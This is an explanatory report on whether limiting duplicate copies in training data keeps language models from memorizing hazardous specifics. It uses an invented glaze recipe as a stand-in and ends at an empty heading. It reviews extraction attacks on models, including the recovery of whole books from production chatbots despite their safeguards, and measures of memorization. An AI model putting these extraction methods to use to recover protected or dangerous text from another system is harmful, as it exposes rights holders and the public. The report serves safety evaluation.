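# Using duplication frequency to limit memorization of hazardous specifics

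## The proposal, and what counts as memorized text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and memorize some of it word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists duplicated text and model size among the main causes. Many developers therefore remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication, partly to stop models from reproducing private or copyrighted material.

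One AI safety proposal would use the same tool to keep models from memorizing hazardous specifics in training text, meaning the exact steps, quantities, conditions and sequences that make a dangerous procedure usable. The general science behind such procedures recurs in many texts and many wordings. The proposal assumes that the exact details occur in only a few texts, and that a model stores them mainly because other sites have copied those texts. If so, limiting the copies should prevent the model from memorizing the details while still letting it learn the science.

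### Tokens, copies and exposures

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's model Beam has a vocabulary of 151,936 of them. At each point in a training text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

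P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each time the model trains on a passage is an exposure, and each exposure tends to raise the probability the model gives to that passage's exact wording. The model has memorized a training passage verbatim when it has stored the passage in a way that makes this probability unusually high. The training rule is the same for a point of grammar and for a melting point, so it doesn't separate text worth learning from text worth forgetting.

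An invented pottery glaze, Marlow Brown, can stand in for a hazardous procedure. Its recipe uses 430 g of feldspar, 245 g of silica, 170 g of whiting, 85 g of kaolin and 62 g of iron oxide. The potter fires the pot to 1,263 °C, holds that temperature for 25 minutes, and lets the kiln cool slowly to 1,040 °C. Those eight numbers are the specifics. The general science, which any pottery course teaches, is that silica forms the glass, feldspar and whiting help it melt, kaolin thickens the melt, and iron colours it.

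Suppose a hobby site publishes the recipe and 39 other sites copy it token for token. Each copy is an exact duplicate. A forum member who writes "calcium carbonate" instead of "whiting" and lists two ingredients in a different order has made a near-duplicate, a passage that shares most of its tokens with the original. A blogger who describes a firing and gives all eight numbers in new sentences has written a paraphrase, which has the same content in different wording.

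Developers often train on the same data more than once, so the number of exposures to a text is the number of copies multiplied by the number of passes. Forty copies and two passes make 80 exposures. Deduplication usually leaves one copy, which reduces the exposures to 2. A frequency cap is less strict: it keeps at most a chosen number of copies, or gives repeated text less weight. A cap of five copies would leave 10 exposures. The blogger's paraphrase doesn't count as a copy, and neither method removes it.

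### How far the assumption holds

Some evidence on how models use their training data is consistent with the idea that general principles appear in many documents and specific details in few. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, when they answered factual and mathematical questions. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to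 others of the same type, often because it showed the method.

Facts do seem to depend on particular texts, and methods on a wide range of them, but the support for this is loose. The mathematics was simple arithmetic and algebra, and the facts included the height of the tallest mountain, which a great many pages state. Ruis and colleagues also studied where knowledge comes from without varying the number of copies of any text, so they did not test what happens to that knowledge when copies are removed.

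The claim that exact details occur in few texts looks weaker. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that "knowledge is rarely represented once in a corpus." Its example is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Tutorials, blog posts and forum answers later conveyed the same content. An obscure procedure plausibly attracts fewer retellings than a celebrated paper, which would help the proposal. But having fewer retellings also narrows the range of cases where limiting copies can help, because the proposal needs details that circulate mostly as copies. A detail found in a single document has no copies to remove, and one that many people have discussed appears in many wordings, which deduplication leaves alone.

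### Reciting, restating and working out

Suppose someone asks a model for the Marlow Brown recipe. The model might recite the hobby site's page word for word, or give the right weights and temperatures in its own words. It might also have memorized nothing of the recipe and work out a serviceable brown glaze from general knowledge of silica, iron and kilns. The person gets a usable recipe in all three cases, but copy control is meant to prevent only recitation.

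A match with the training data does not prove that a model memorized the passage. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe a case with Pythia 6.9B, a research model whose training data is public. Given the start of a list of liver-enzyme abbreviations, the model continued it word for word. That continuation occurs only once in the training data, so the model appeared to have memorized it after a single exposure. But a version saved before the model was trained on the passage produced the same words, which showed that general competence was enough. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, make the same point about templates such as numbered lists, which a model can complete perfectly without having seen the particular list. To test soundly for memorization, researchers therefore have to ask what the model would have produced if the passage had been missing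 from its training data.

Arbitrary numbers make this easier. If general knowledge left fifty equally plausible values for each of the eight numbers in Marlow Brown, a model whose training data didn't include the recipe would produce all eight about once in 39 trillion attempts. A model that gives all eight has almost certainly learned them from somewhere, though not necessarily from the hobby site's wording. It may therefore be able to restate the recipe without reciting the site's text.

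Lee and colleagues found that training a model on rewritten documents taught it more of their content, but less of their exact wording, than training on the originals. They collected 36 papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the training data of OLMo-2, an openly released model, and had other language models rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed training the 7-billion-parameter version, keeping the number of relevant tokens equal across conditions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents rose from 34.3% to 37.2% after training on the originals, and to 42.3% after training on the rewrites alone. The average log-probability it gave to exact phrases from the originals, where higher means more likely, rose from −16.30 to −10.00 after training on the originals, but only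 to −11.99 after training on the rewrites. The differences in accuracy are modest, but they suggest that limiting copies of a text may not stop a model from learning its content through rewrites.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a model can use a fact it has learned. They trained small models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One condition repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a vessel made of the metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and graded each answer twice. Lenient grading accepted any answer that contained the fact, while strict grading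 required the right conclusion. After training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the models could often state the fact but not apply it. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training much longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve scores on questions that required applying the fact.

These results come from fine-tuning on one fact at a time, which is very different from training a large model from scratch. If the pattern carries over, though, a model learns to quote a fact from many copies of one wording and learns to use it from varied wordings. Deduplication removes the copies but leaves the varied wordings, so the model could still learn to use the fact.

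A model can work out an answer without a stored recipe. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and other cities.

No single document in the fine-tuning data identified the city. When asked afterwards, with none of the distances in the prompt, the model could name it as Paris and answer questions about its food. The researchers called the ability unreliable, and it failed on some of the harder tasks. But current models probably do better, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, both models are now old, and the tests did not let them reason step by step before answering. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model can likewise derive hazardous knowledge a developer has removed if enough of the underlying science remains. Copy control deliberately keeps that science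 in place. The model's task is also easier than the odds of one in 39 trillion suggest, because it does not have to arrive at Marlow Brown's own numbers and can use any combination that melts properly and comes out brown.

*SoK*, a survey by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), distinguishes memorized wording, facts and ideas. It points out that a correct answer does not show whether the model remembered it, reasoned its way to it or guessed. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because someone who wants help with a dangerous procedure does not care whether the instructions match a web page. A developer could eliminate recitation, pass every test for it, and still release a model that gives usable instructions for dangerous procedures.

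### Removing copies and removing subjects

Copy control is less drastic than removing a subject from the training data altogether, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it, and trained models from scratch on the rest. A filter like this selects text by subject, while deduplication selects it by how often it occurs. Applied to pottery, a subject filter would delete the hobby site's page, the forum copy, the blogger's paraphrase and perhaps a good deal of ordinary glaze chemistry. Deduplication would keep one copy of the recipe and all of the chemistry.

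Copy control is appealing because nobody has to recognize hazardous text to apply it. It treats a software licence and a weapons manual alike, so it also covers dangers that no one has thought to list. But because it doesn't distinguish between them, it always leaves a copy of the manual in the training data. Neither method stops a model from using dangerous material that a search tool or a user supplies, a limitation that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes of data curation in general.

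### Deduplication as a safety measure in practice

Developers already use deduplication to limit memorization. In the Beam report, Reflection AI lists the steps it took to reduce safety risks while preparing the training data. The first step listed is removing duplicate and near-duplicate sequences, which the company says it did to reduce the risk of memorization. It also filtered for personal data and sexual content, and left filters tailored to individual harms for later models. The report is good evidence that a developer regards deduplication as a safety measure, but much weaker evidence that anyone relies on it to keep hazardous specifics out of a model.

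Deduplication practice also varies. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, omits exact repeats within each source to limit harmful memorization but deliberately keeps near-duplicates across sources. The paper cites another team whose models got worse after it removed near-duplicates from its whole collection.

The Beam report shows how much repetition there is to remove. Reflection AI began with 245 billion web pages, and 97 billion remained after exact deduplication. Removing near-duplicates then cut the text, excluding non-English pages, from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. After further filtering, the company put some repetition back because good text is scarce. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.73 passes. Reflection AI capped repetition of English web text at about two passes because this made training more efficient.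 Scientific and technical text, where hazardous specifics would most likely appear, went through an average of 2.11 passes. Beam would have trained on a single surviving copy of Marlow Brown in that part of the data about twice.

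## How extraction attacks measure stored text

A developer who limits copies needs to check that the model has stored less text. Researchers usually do this by extraction, or getting the model to output a memorized training passage exactly or nearly exactly. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization, which concerns what a model's parameters hold, from extraction, which concerns what the model outputs. Any extracted passage must have been stored, but a model can also store passages that nobody manages to extract.

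### Generating text and ranking it

An early attack on large language models needed no access to the training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) ran it on GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third of the samples had no prompt, a third had no prompt but extra randomness in the opening tokens, and a third started from a few words of web text. They then ranked the samples by membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a passage was in its training data.

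The simplest membership-inference score is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)] )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, while a perplexity of 50 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does text that is merely easy to predict, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a repeated phrase. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity on each sample with a second measure of how predictable the sample was, either the perplexity of a smaller version of GPT-2 or the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. A counting sequence compresses well, so low perplexity on it is little evidence of memorization.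 But if GPT-2 has low perplexity on a web address full of random characters, which compresses badly, the model has probably stored it.

Three ways of generating text and six scores gave the researchers 18 combinations. They inspected 100 high-ranking samples from each and, with OpenAI checking against the training data, confirmed 604 of the 1,800 as memorized. The ranking made a large difference. Among samples generated without a prompt, 9% of those picked by perplexity alone were memorized, compared with 67% of those picked by the zlib comparison among samples prompted with web text. Most of the recovered text was ordinary material, such as news headlines, error logs and licences, but 35 samples contained random-looking strings and 10 contained lists of numbers.

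OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, then trained the model on each remaining document about 12 times. Some of the strings that Carlini and colleagues recovered came from just one document, although a string could occur more than once within it.

Researchers often summarize a membership-inference score by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) measured how much such scores help an attacker. They took 1,000 passages that each occur once in the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each passage, they gave the model the start, generated 20 continuations and ranked them.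 Even the best combination of methods ranked the true continuation first only about 51% of the time.

They then tried to tell the right guesses from the wrong ones. With continuations generated the same way, the best score had an AUC of 87.9%, compared with 82.6% for the plain probability of the text. But a cutoff on the best score that let through 5% of the wrong guesses let through only 40.9% of the right ones. The passages also came from a benchmark whose creators had picked text that was fairly easy to extract. An attacker who gets a plausible recipe out of a model may therefore have no reliable way to tell whether it is the real one.

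### The standard test

A developer has the training data and can test directly whether the model has stored a text. In the standard test, the developer gives the model the first 50 tokens (roughly 37 English words) of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts a success if the model outputs the next 50 exactly. For Marlow Brown, the tester would supply the opening of the hobby site's page and see whether the model continues with the site's exact wording and numbers.

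Tests with known training text find far more memorization than blind attacks do. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, memorized at least 1% of its training data, whereas the attack on GPT-2 had identified only about 600 examples in 40 GB of text. The models differ, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) suggests two further reasons for such gaps. Real training text may be a much better prompt, or blind attacks may already produce much training text that researchers could not verify.

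The probability of the right continuation is again a product, this time of the probabilities of the 50 tokens that follow the prompt, so it shrinks quickly as those probabilities fall. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.61. At 0.9 per token the figure is about 0.005, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a thousand trillion. An exact 50-token match is therefore good evidence of memorization, because a model is unlikely to produce one unless it gives almost every correct token a probability close to 1.

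The standard test usually has the model pick its most likely token at every step, a method called greedy decoding, which gives only one output per prompt. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Given 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model assigned the exact continuation a probability of 0.1431. The greedy output differed slightly from the book, so the standard test would record a failed extraction. But chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a user sampling this way would get the exact text about once in seven attempts.

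### Many attempts and small differences

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.001 of continuing the Marlow Brown page exactly. The chance of at least one exact continuation is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use 0.001 as the cutoff for calling a passage extractable, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.87 per token. Somebody who doesn't already know the recipe would still have to recognize the right output among 3,000, so extracting it takes more work than generating the outputs.

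Exact matching also misses outputs that differ only trivially from the original. Near-verbatim extraction allows a few changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues accept up to five, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The probability of near-verbatim extraction is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations within five changes of the original. There are far too many of these to add up one by one, and estimating the sum well by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead used beam search, which builds many continuations at once and keeps the 20 likeliest partial ones at each step. They then added up the probabilities of the finished continuations that were close enough to the original. This total can miss some near-matches, so it is a lower bound on the true probability, but it takes only about as much computation as 20 samples.

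For the *Gatsby* passage, the minimum came to 0.716, about five times the probability of the exact text. The researchers also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the largest of the OLMo 2 models:

| Way of testing | Exact match | Up to five changes |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Extraction rates for the same model and passages differ by a factor of four depending on the test. The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so chance doesn't seem to explain the higher rates from looser tests. A developer who reports only the rate for exact matches under greedy decoding omits most of the text that a patient user could extract.

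### Whole books from production systems

Production systems, the chatbots and similar services that companies sell to the public, come with safeguards against reciting training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that came out in the same order as in the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered the following:

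| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different settings for each one and reported the run that recovered the most. This book is also not typical. Most runs on eleven books still under copyright recovered 10% or less, although the researchers extracted at least 94% of two of those books, and of two older classics, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems were trained, and none of the systems could continue it.

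GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the system refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one Llama model from before and after safety training and found that such training can hide stored text without erasing it. Models with openly released parameters can store just as much text. Cooper reports that he and his colleagues had earlier extracted the entire text of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B.

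These results show that models can keep more than scattered fragments of their training data, but they are weaker evidence about hazardous specifics. Many people have copied and quoted a famous novel, and the researchers chose most of the books because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B memorized them heavily. A model may memorize much less of a page that one hobby site published and 39 others copied.

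### Unseen text as a baseline

As the liver-enzyme list showed, a model can match its training data without having memorized it, and short matches are especially weak evidence. Cooper criticizes Liu and colleagues on this point because their main measure of how much of a book they had recovered counted matches as short as five words. They also pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt, which made coincidental matches more likely. Cooper accepts their longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

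Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose running the same test on training text and on comparable text that the model can't have seen, and using the success rate on the unseen text as the baseline. For OLMo 2 32B, they took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens in each test.

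The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. The baseline from unseen passages was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives, though the comparison can't identify which ones. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, against a baseline of 0.04%. That baseline was too high because it came from a single "unseen" passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

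The same method can judge one passage at a time. The tester scores the passage by the probability the model gives it, scores N unseen passages in the same way, and counts the number c of unseen passages that score at least as high. The chance that an unseen passage would do so well is then at most

(1 + c) / (N + 1)

If none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high as the passage in question, this figure is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. It holds only if the unseen passages are comparable. For Marlow Brown, good comparisons would be glaze recipes of the same length and layout that potters wrote after the model's training ended. If the model predicts their weights and temperatures as well as it predicts Marlow Brown's, it is using general patterns in glaze recipes.

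A longer continuation can count as evidence of memorization at a much lower probability. In the Wikipedia experiment, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to stand out from unseen text, while a 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009. When the researchers set the cutoffs so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass, the 50-token test found memorization in 2.64% of the training passages and the 10-token test in 1.06%. Before they subtracted the baseline for unseen text, the 10-token test had seemed to detect far more memorization than the 50-token test.

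Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use a measure that needs no unseen text. They divide the probability of a continuation after its own prompt by its average probability after 5,000 other prompts from the training data. A low ratio means the continuation is common enough that the model also readily produces it after other prompts. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that a simpler test would call memorized did not count as memorized under this one. The share was highest for names four tokens long. It was still around 40% for a set of 50-token passages that each occur once in the training data.

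That 40% is hard to reconcile with the tiny baseline that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found for 50-token passages. The two groups used different models, texts and cutoffs, and measured different things. Tiwari and colleagues test whether a continuation is tied to one particular prompt, so a phrase that a model has learned from many places can fail their test. That may be the right result for copyright or privacy, but it is little reassurance about hazardous specifics, because a number that a model gives after many different prompts is, if anything, easier to obtain.

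### What a failed extraction leaves open

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) calls extraction an imperfect measurement tool, because a failed attempt doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized a passage, though a successful one is evidence that it has. The model may have refused, or a greedy output may have diverged from the passage after a single wrong token. The passage may also be so unlikely to follow the prompt that no realistic number of attempts would produce it.

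Much of the text a model has memorized can be too improbable to extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to every 50-token stretch of several books in its training data. For each book, they took a later, unseen book by the same author, removed its quotations from older works, and used the highest probability of any remaining stretch as the cutoff for memorization. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of a third novel, *Killer Instinct*. But with up to 100,000 attempts per stretch, a user could expect to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The cutoffs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even at a probability of 10⁻²¹, a stretch would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear with 95% confidence, which at a thousand attempts per second is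 nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the cutoff and can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts.

A weakly memorized passage is harmless as long as the prompt stays the same, but a different prompt can change its probability of being extracted. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested 50,000 web passages on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without another document in front of the prompt. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was above a cutoff of about 1 in 9 million. The extra document pushed more passages below the cutoff than above it, but some became extractable only when other text came first, so the usual test with a bare prompt would have missed them. The effect was modest. Nearly all the changes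 were in passages close to the cutoff, longer prompts made the results more stable, and strongly memorized text stayed extractable whatever came before it.

Researchers mostly try to avoid false claims of memorization, and they accept that they will miss some real cases. That makes sense when the evidence may be used in a copyright lawsuit. But a developer who wants to show that limiting copies has kept a dangerous procedure out of a model needs to avoid missed cases, because each one wrongly supports the claim. Extraction tests can still show whether one model recites less than another under the same conditions, but they can't prove that a particular passage is absent from a model.

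### When a few numbers matter

Extraction tests score whole passages, but the danger in a hazardous procedure may lie in a few values. Suppose that a 50-token stretch of the Marlow Brown page contains all eight numbers, at one token each for simplicity, and 42 tokens of connecting words. One model gives each correct number a probability close to 1 but tends to phrase the rest differently, giving each of the site's connecting words a probability of 0.5. It assigns the stretch a probability of about 0.5⁴², or 2 in 10 trillion. Another model gives each connecting word a probability of 0.99 but spreads its probability for each number evenly over fifty values. It assigns the stretch a probability of 0.99⁴² × (1/50)⁸, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are far below the 0.001 cutoff, so the test gives the same result for both models, although only the first can give a potter the recipe.

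Near-verbatim matching doesn't fix this. An output that gets five of the eight numbers wrong and everything else right is within five changes of the original, so it counts as a successful extraction, although the glaze would probably fail. The rule that Ahmed and colleagues used for books would exclude the recipe if it were shorter than 100 words.

A test for hazardous specifics would have to score the values themselves, and arbitrary values help because they are hard to guess. If each of the recipe's eight numbers had fifty plausible values and each guess were independent, a model that had never seen the recipe would get at least three right only about once in 2,400 attempts. Three correct numbers would therefore be good evidence of storage, even if the model's wording differed so much from the site's that a passage-based test would record a failure. But real quantities are rarely so arbitrary.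 Kiln temperatures cluster around a few common values, so the tester would need recipes the model had never seen to measure how often it guesses right.

Al Sahili and colleagues ran a test of this kind with phone numbers. They fine-tuned two small open models on about 16,500 emails, including 1,000 that contained a phone number and appeared only once. They then gave the models the exact text leading up to each number and checked only the digits. Llama-3.2-1B got 33.5% of the numbers exactly right and Qwen-2.5-1.5B got 44.8%, and the rates were higher for emails that the researchers had repeated. One copy was evidently enough for a large share of the numbers. But each email has far more weight in a fine-tuning set of this size than it would among the trillions of tokens in a large model's training data. The test also doesn't measure how often a model would give the right numbers to somebody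 who asks for a brown glaze in their own words, without the exact text that came before those numbers.

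## Repetition and recitation in models already trained

If a model's training data is available, researchers can count how often each passage occurs and check whether the model recites frequently repeated passages more readily. Carlini and colleagues did this on a small scale when they attacked GPT-2. One document in its training data listed many web addresses, some of them hundreds of times. The full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 output every address that occurred at least 33 times. A 345-million-parameter version output half the addresses, and a 117-million-parameter version output none. All the repeats were inside one document, so removing duplicate documents would have left them in place.

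### From one copy to ten

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) made the first detailed measurement of how repetition affects recitation, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They had models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, and searched that text for 100-character sequences from the models' training data. They then estimated how often a model would output each sequence if it generated as much text as it had trained on. On average, a sequence that appeared 10 times in the training data came out about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The increase was similarly steep for longer sequences and for other ways of sampling tokens.

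If the output rate follows a power law in the number of copies d,

rate(d) = c × dᵏ

then a thousandfold rise from a tenfold increase in copies means that 10ᵏ = 1,000, so k is about 3. Halving the copies would multiply the rate by (1/2)³, or one eighth. Going from 40 copies of the Marlow Brown page to 20 would therefore cut unprompted recitation to an eighth, a cap of five copies would cut it to 1/512, and deduplication to one copy would cut it to 1/64,000. These figures stretch an average over one to ten copies well beyond that range, so only the direction and rough size of the effect deserve much trust. A model that output text exactly in proportion to its frequency would have an exponent of 1, and halving the copies would only halve the rate.

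Kandpal and colleagues also followed a 117-million-parameter model through training. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the rate at which the model output a passage, regardless of how many copies the data contained. Doubling the copies adds the same number of exposures, but the power law implies an eightfold rise. Part of the difference arises because doubling the copies also doubles the passage's share of the training data, while extra passes leave that share unchanged. A model that only matched frequencies would therefore output the passage twice as often when its copies doubled. Dividing the eightfold rise by two leaves a factor of about four for copies, which is fairly close to the factor of three for passes, given how rough the estimates are.

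Duplication also made recited text easier to recognize. Kandpal and colleagues applied three of the membership-inference scores from the GPT-2 attack to text generated by a 345-million-parameter model. The AUC reached 90% for sequences with many copies in the training data but was close to 50%, the same as guessing, for sequences with one. Even so, at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 0.1% of novel text, the best score identified about 10% of single-copy sequences and as many as 60% of heavily copied ones. But only about one generated sequence in 1,000 came from the training data. At that rate, about 9% of flagged sequences would be real cases if the score identified 10% of them, and about 38% would be if it identified 60%. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, reports that membership inference on the Pythia models barely beats guessing, partly because those models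 went through their data only about once.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

Somebody looking for a recipe would prompt the model for it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a paper from a team led by Google researchers, reports prompted tests on the GPT-Neo family, four models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of text. A random sample would contain very little heavily copied text, so the team picked 1,000 passages for each of many ranges of copy counts, and repeated this for passages of different lengths. They used the standard test, except that the prompt was everything before a passage's last 50 tokens.

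The share of extractable passages rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of copies:

share(d) ≈ a + b × log₁₀(d)

Between 2 and 900 copies, each halving of the number of copies lowers the recitation rate by the same number of percentage points, so going from 800 copies to 400 lowers it no more than going from 8 to 4. Models rarely recited passages with only a few copies, but they did recite some.

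The other two relations had the same form. A model ten times as large recited 19 percentage points more of the passages. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the extractable share rose from 33% with a 50-token prompt to 65% with a 450-token prompt. A developer who tests only short prompts would therefore miss much of what the model has stored. Long prompts add less risk for a procedure than for a novel, though, because somebody who can supply 450 tokens of a procedure may already have most of it.

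The team oversampled copied text, which inflates all these percentages. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model completed about 7% and the smallest about 4%. To see how much of the effect was just good prediction, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the oversampled passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so prediction alone can't explain most of the result.

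The chance that a model will recite a passage copied a given number of times also depends on how the model trains. T5, a Google model family that learns by filling in deleted words, memorized far less than GPT-Neo. A 3-billion-parameter T5 perfectly restored 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6% of such passages from 150-token prompts.

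### Why one curve is steep and the other is gentle

The two studies measured different things, which helps explain why their results seem to disagree about how much each copy matters. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, distinguish between text that somebody can extract without access to the training data and text that a tester can discover by supplying its true beginning. Kandpal and colleagues measured something close to the former, and the Google-led team measured the latter. The studies also calculated their results differently. An average output rate has no practical ceiling, so a few passages that the model outputs constantly can dominate it. In the prompted test, each passage counts once, however far it exceeds the level needed to pass.

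A made-up example shows how both curves can hold at once. Suppose a model recites a passage whenever the passage's probability is above some cutoff, and the probabilities of single-copy passages are spread evenly over the 15 powers of ten below that cutoff. If ten times as many copies make every passage 1,000 times as probable, each moves up three powers of ten and the top fifth cross the cutoff, so the extractable share rises by 20 percentage points. Another tenfold increase in copies adds another 20 points. Halving the copies would make each passage an eighth as probable but lower the extractable share by only about 6 points.

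The steep curve is the relevant one for accidental recitation, and it favours copy control. But an eightfold reduction may achieve little against a user willing to try many times. If it lowers the probability of the right continuation from 0.5 to about 0.06, the user still has a 95% chance of seeing it within 47 attempts.

### Larger models

Prashanth and colleagues examined passages that Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters had memorized. At every model size, most of these passages had at least six copies in the training data. But the share that was neither heavily copied nor an obvious template grew from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Removing copies does not stop a model from memorizing such text, which it stores after very few exposures.

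In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched complete training collections for text that matched model outputs. The largest model they tested was OLMo 3 32B, whose collection contains about 6 trillion tokens. When this model was given no prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. Most of the matching text was ordinary repeated material. Of 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, 72 were code or coding exercises. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, less than 3% of outputs contained such long matches across all the models tested.

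Repetition did not explain all recitation. For Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained long passages that occur only once in its training data. However, a passage that occurs only once, such as a standard licence with one unusual name in it, can still consist largely of repeated text.

If a developer tests a frequency cap on a small model, that model's failure to recite a passage is weak evidence that a larger model won't recite it. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) reports how many of the passages that Pythia 12B had memorized were also memorized by smaller models trained on the same data in the same order. The 70-million-parameter model had memorized 20% of them and the 1.4-billion-parameter model 55%. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized 80%, but training it takes more than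 half the computation of training Pythia 12B.

### Addresses and phone numbers

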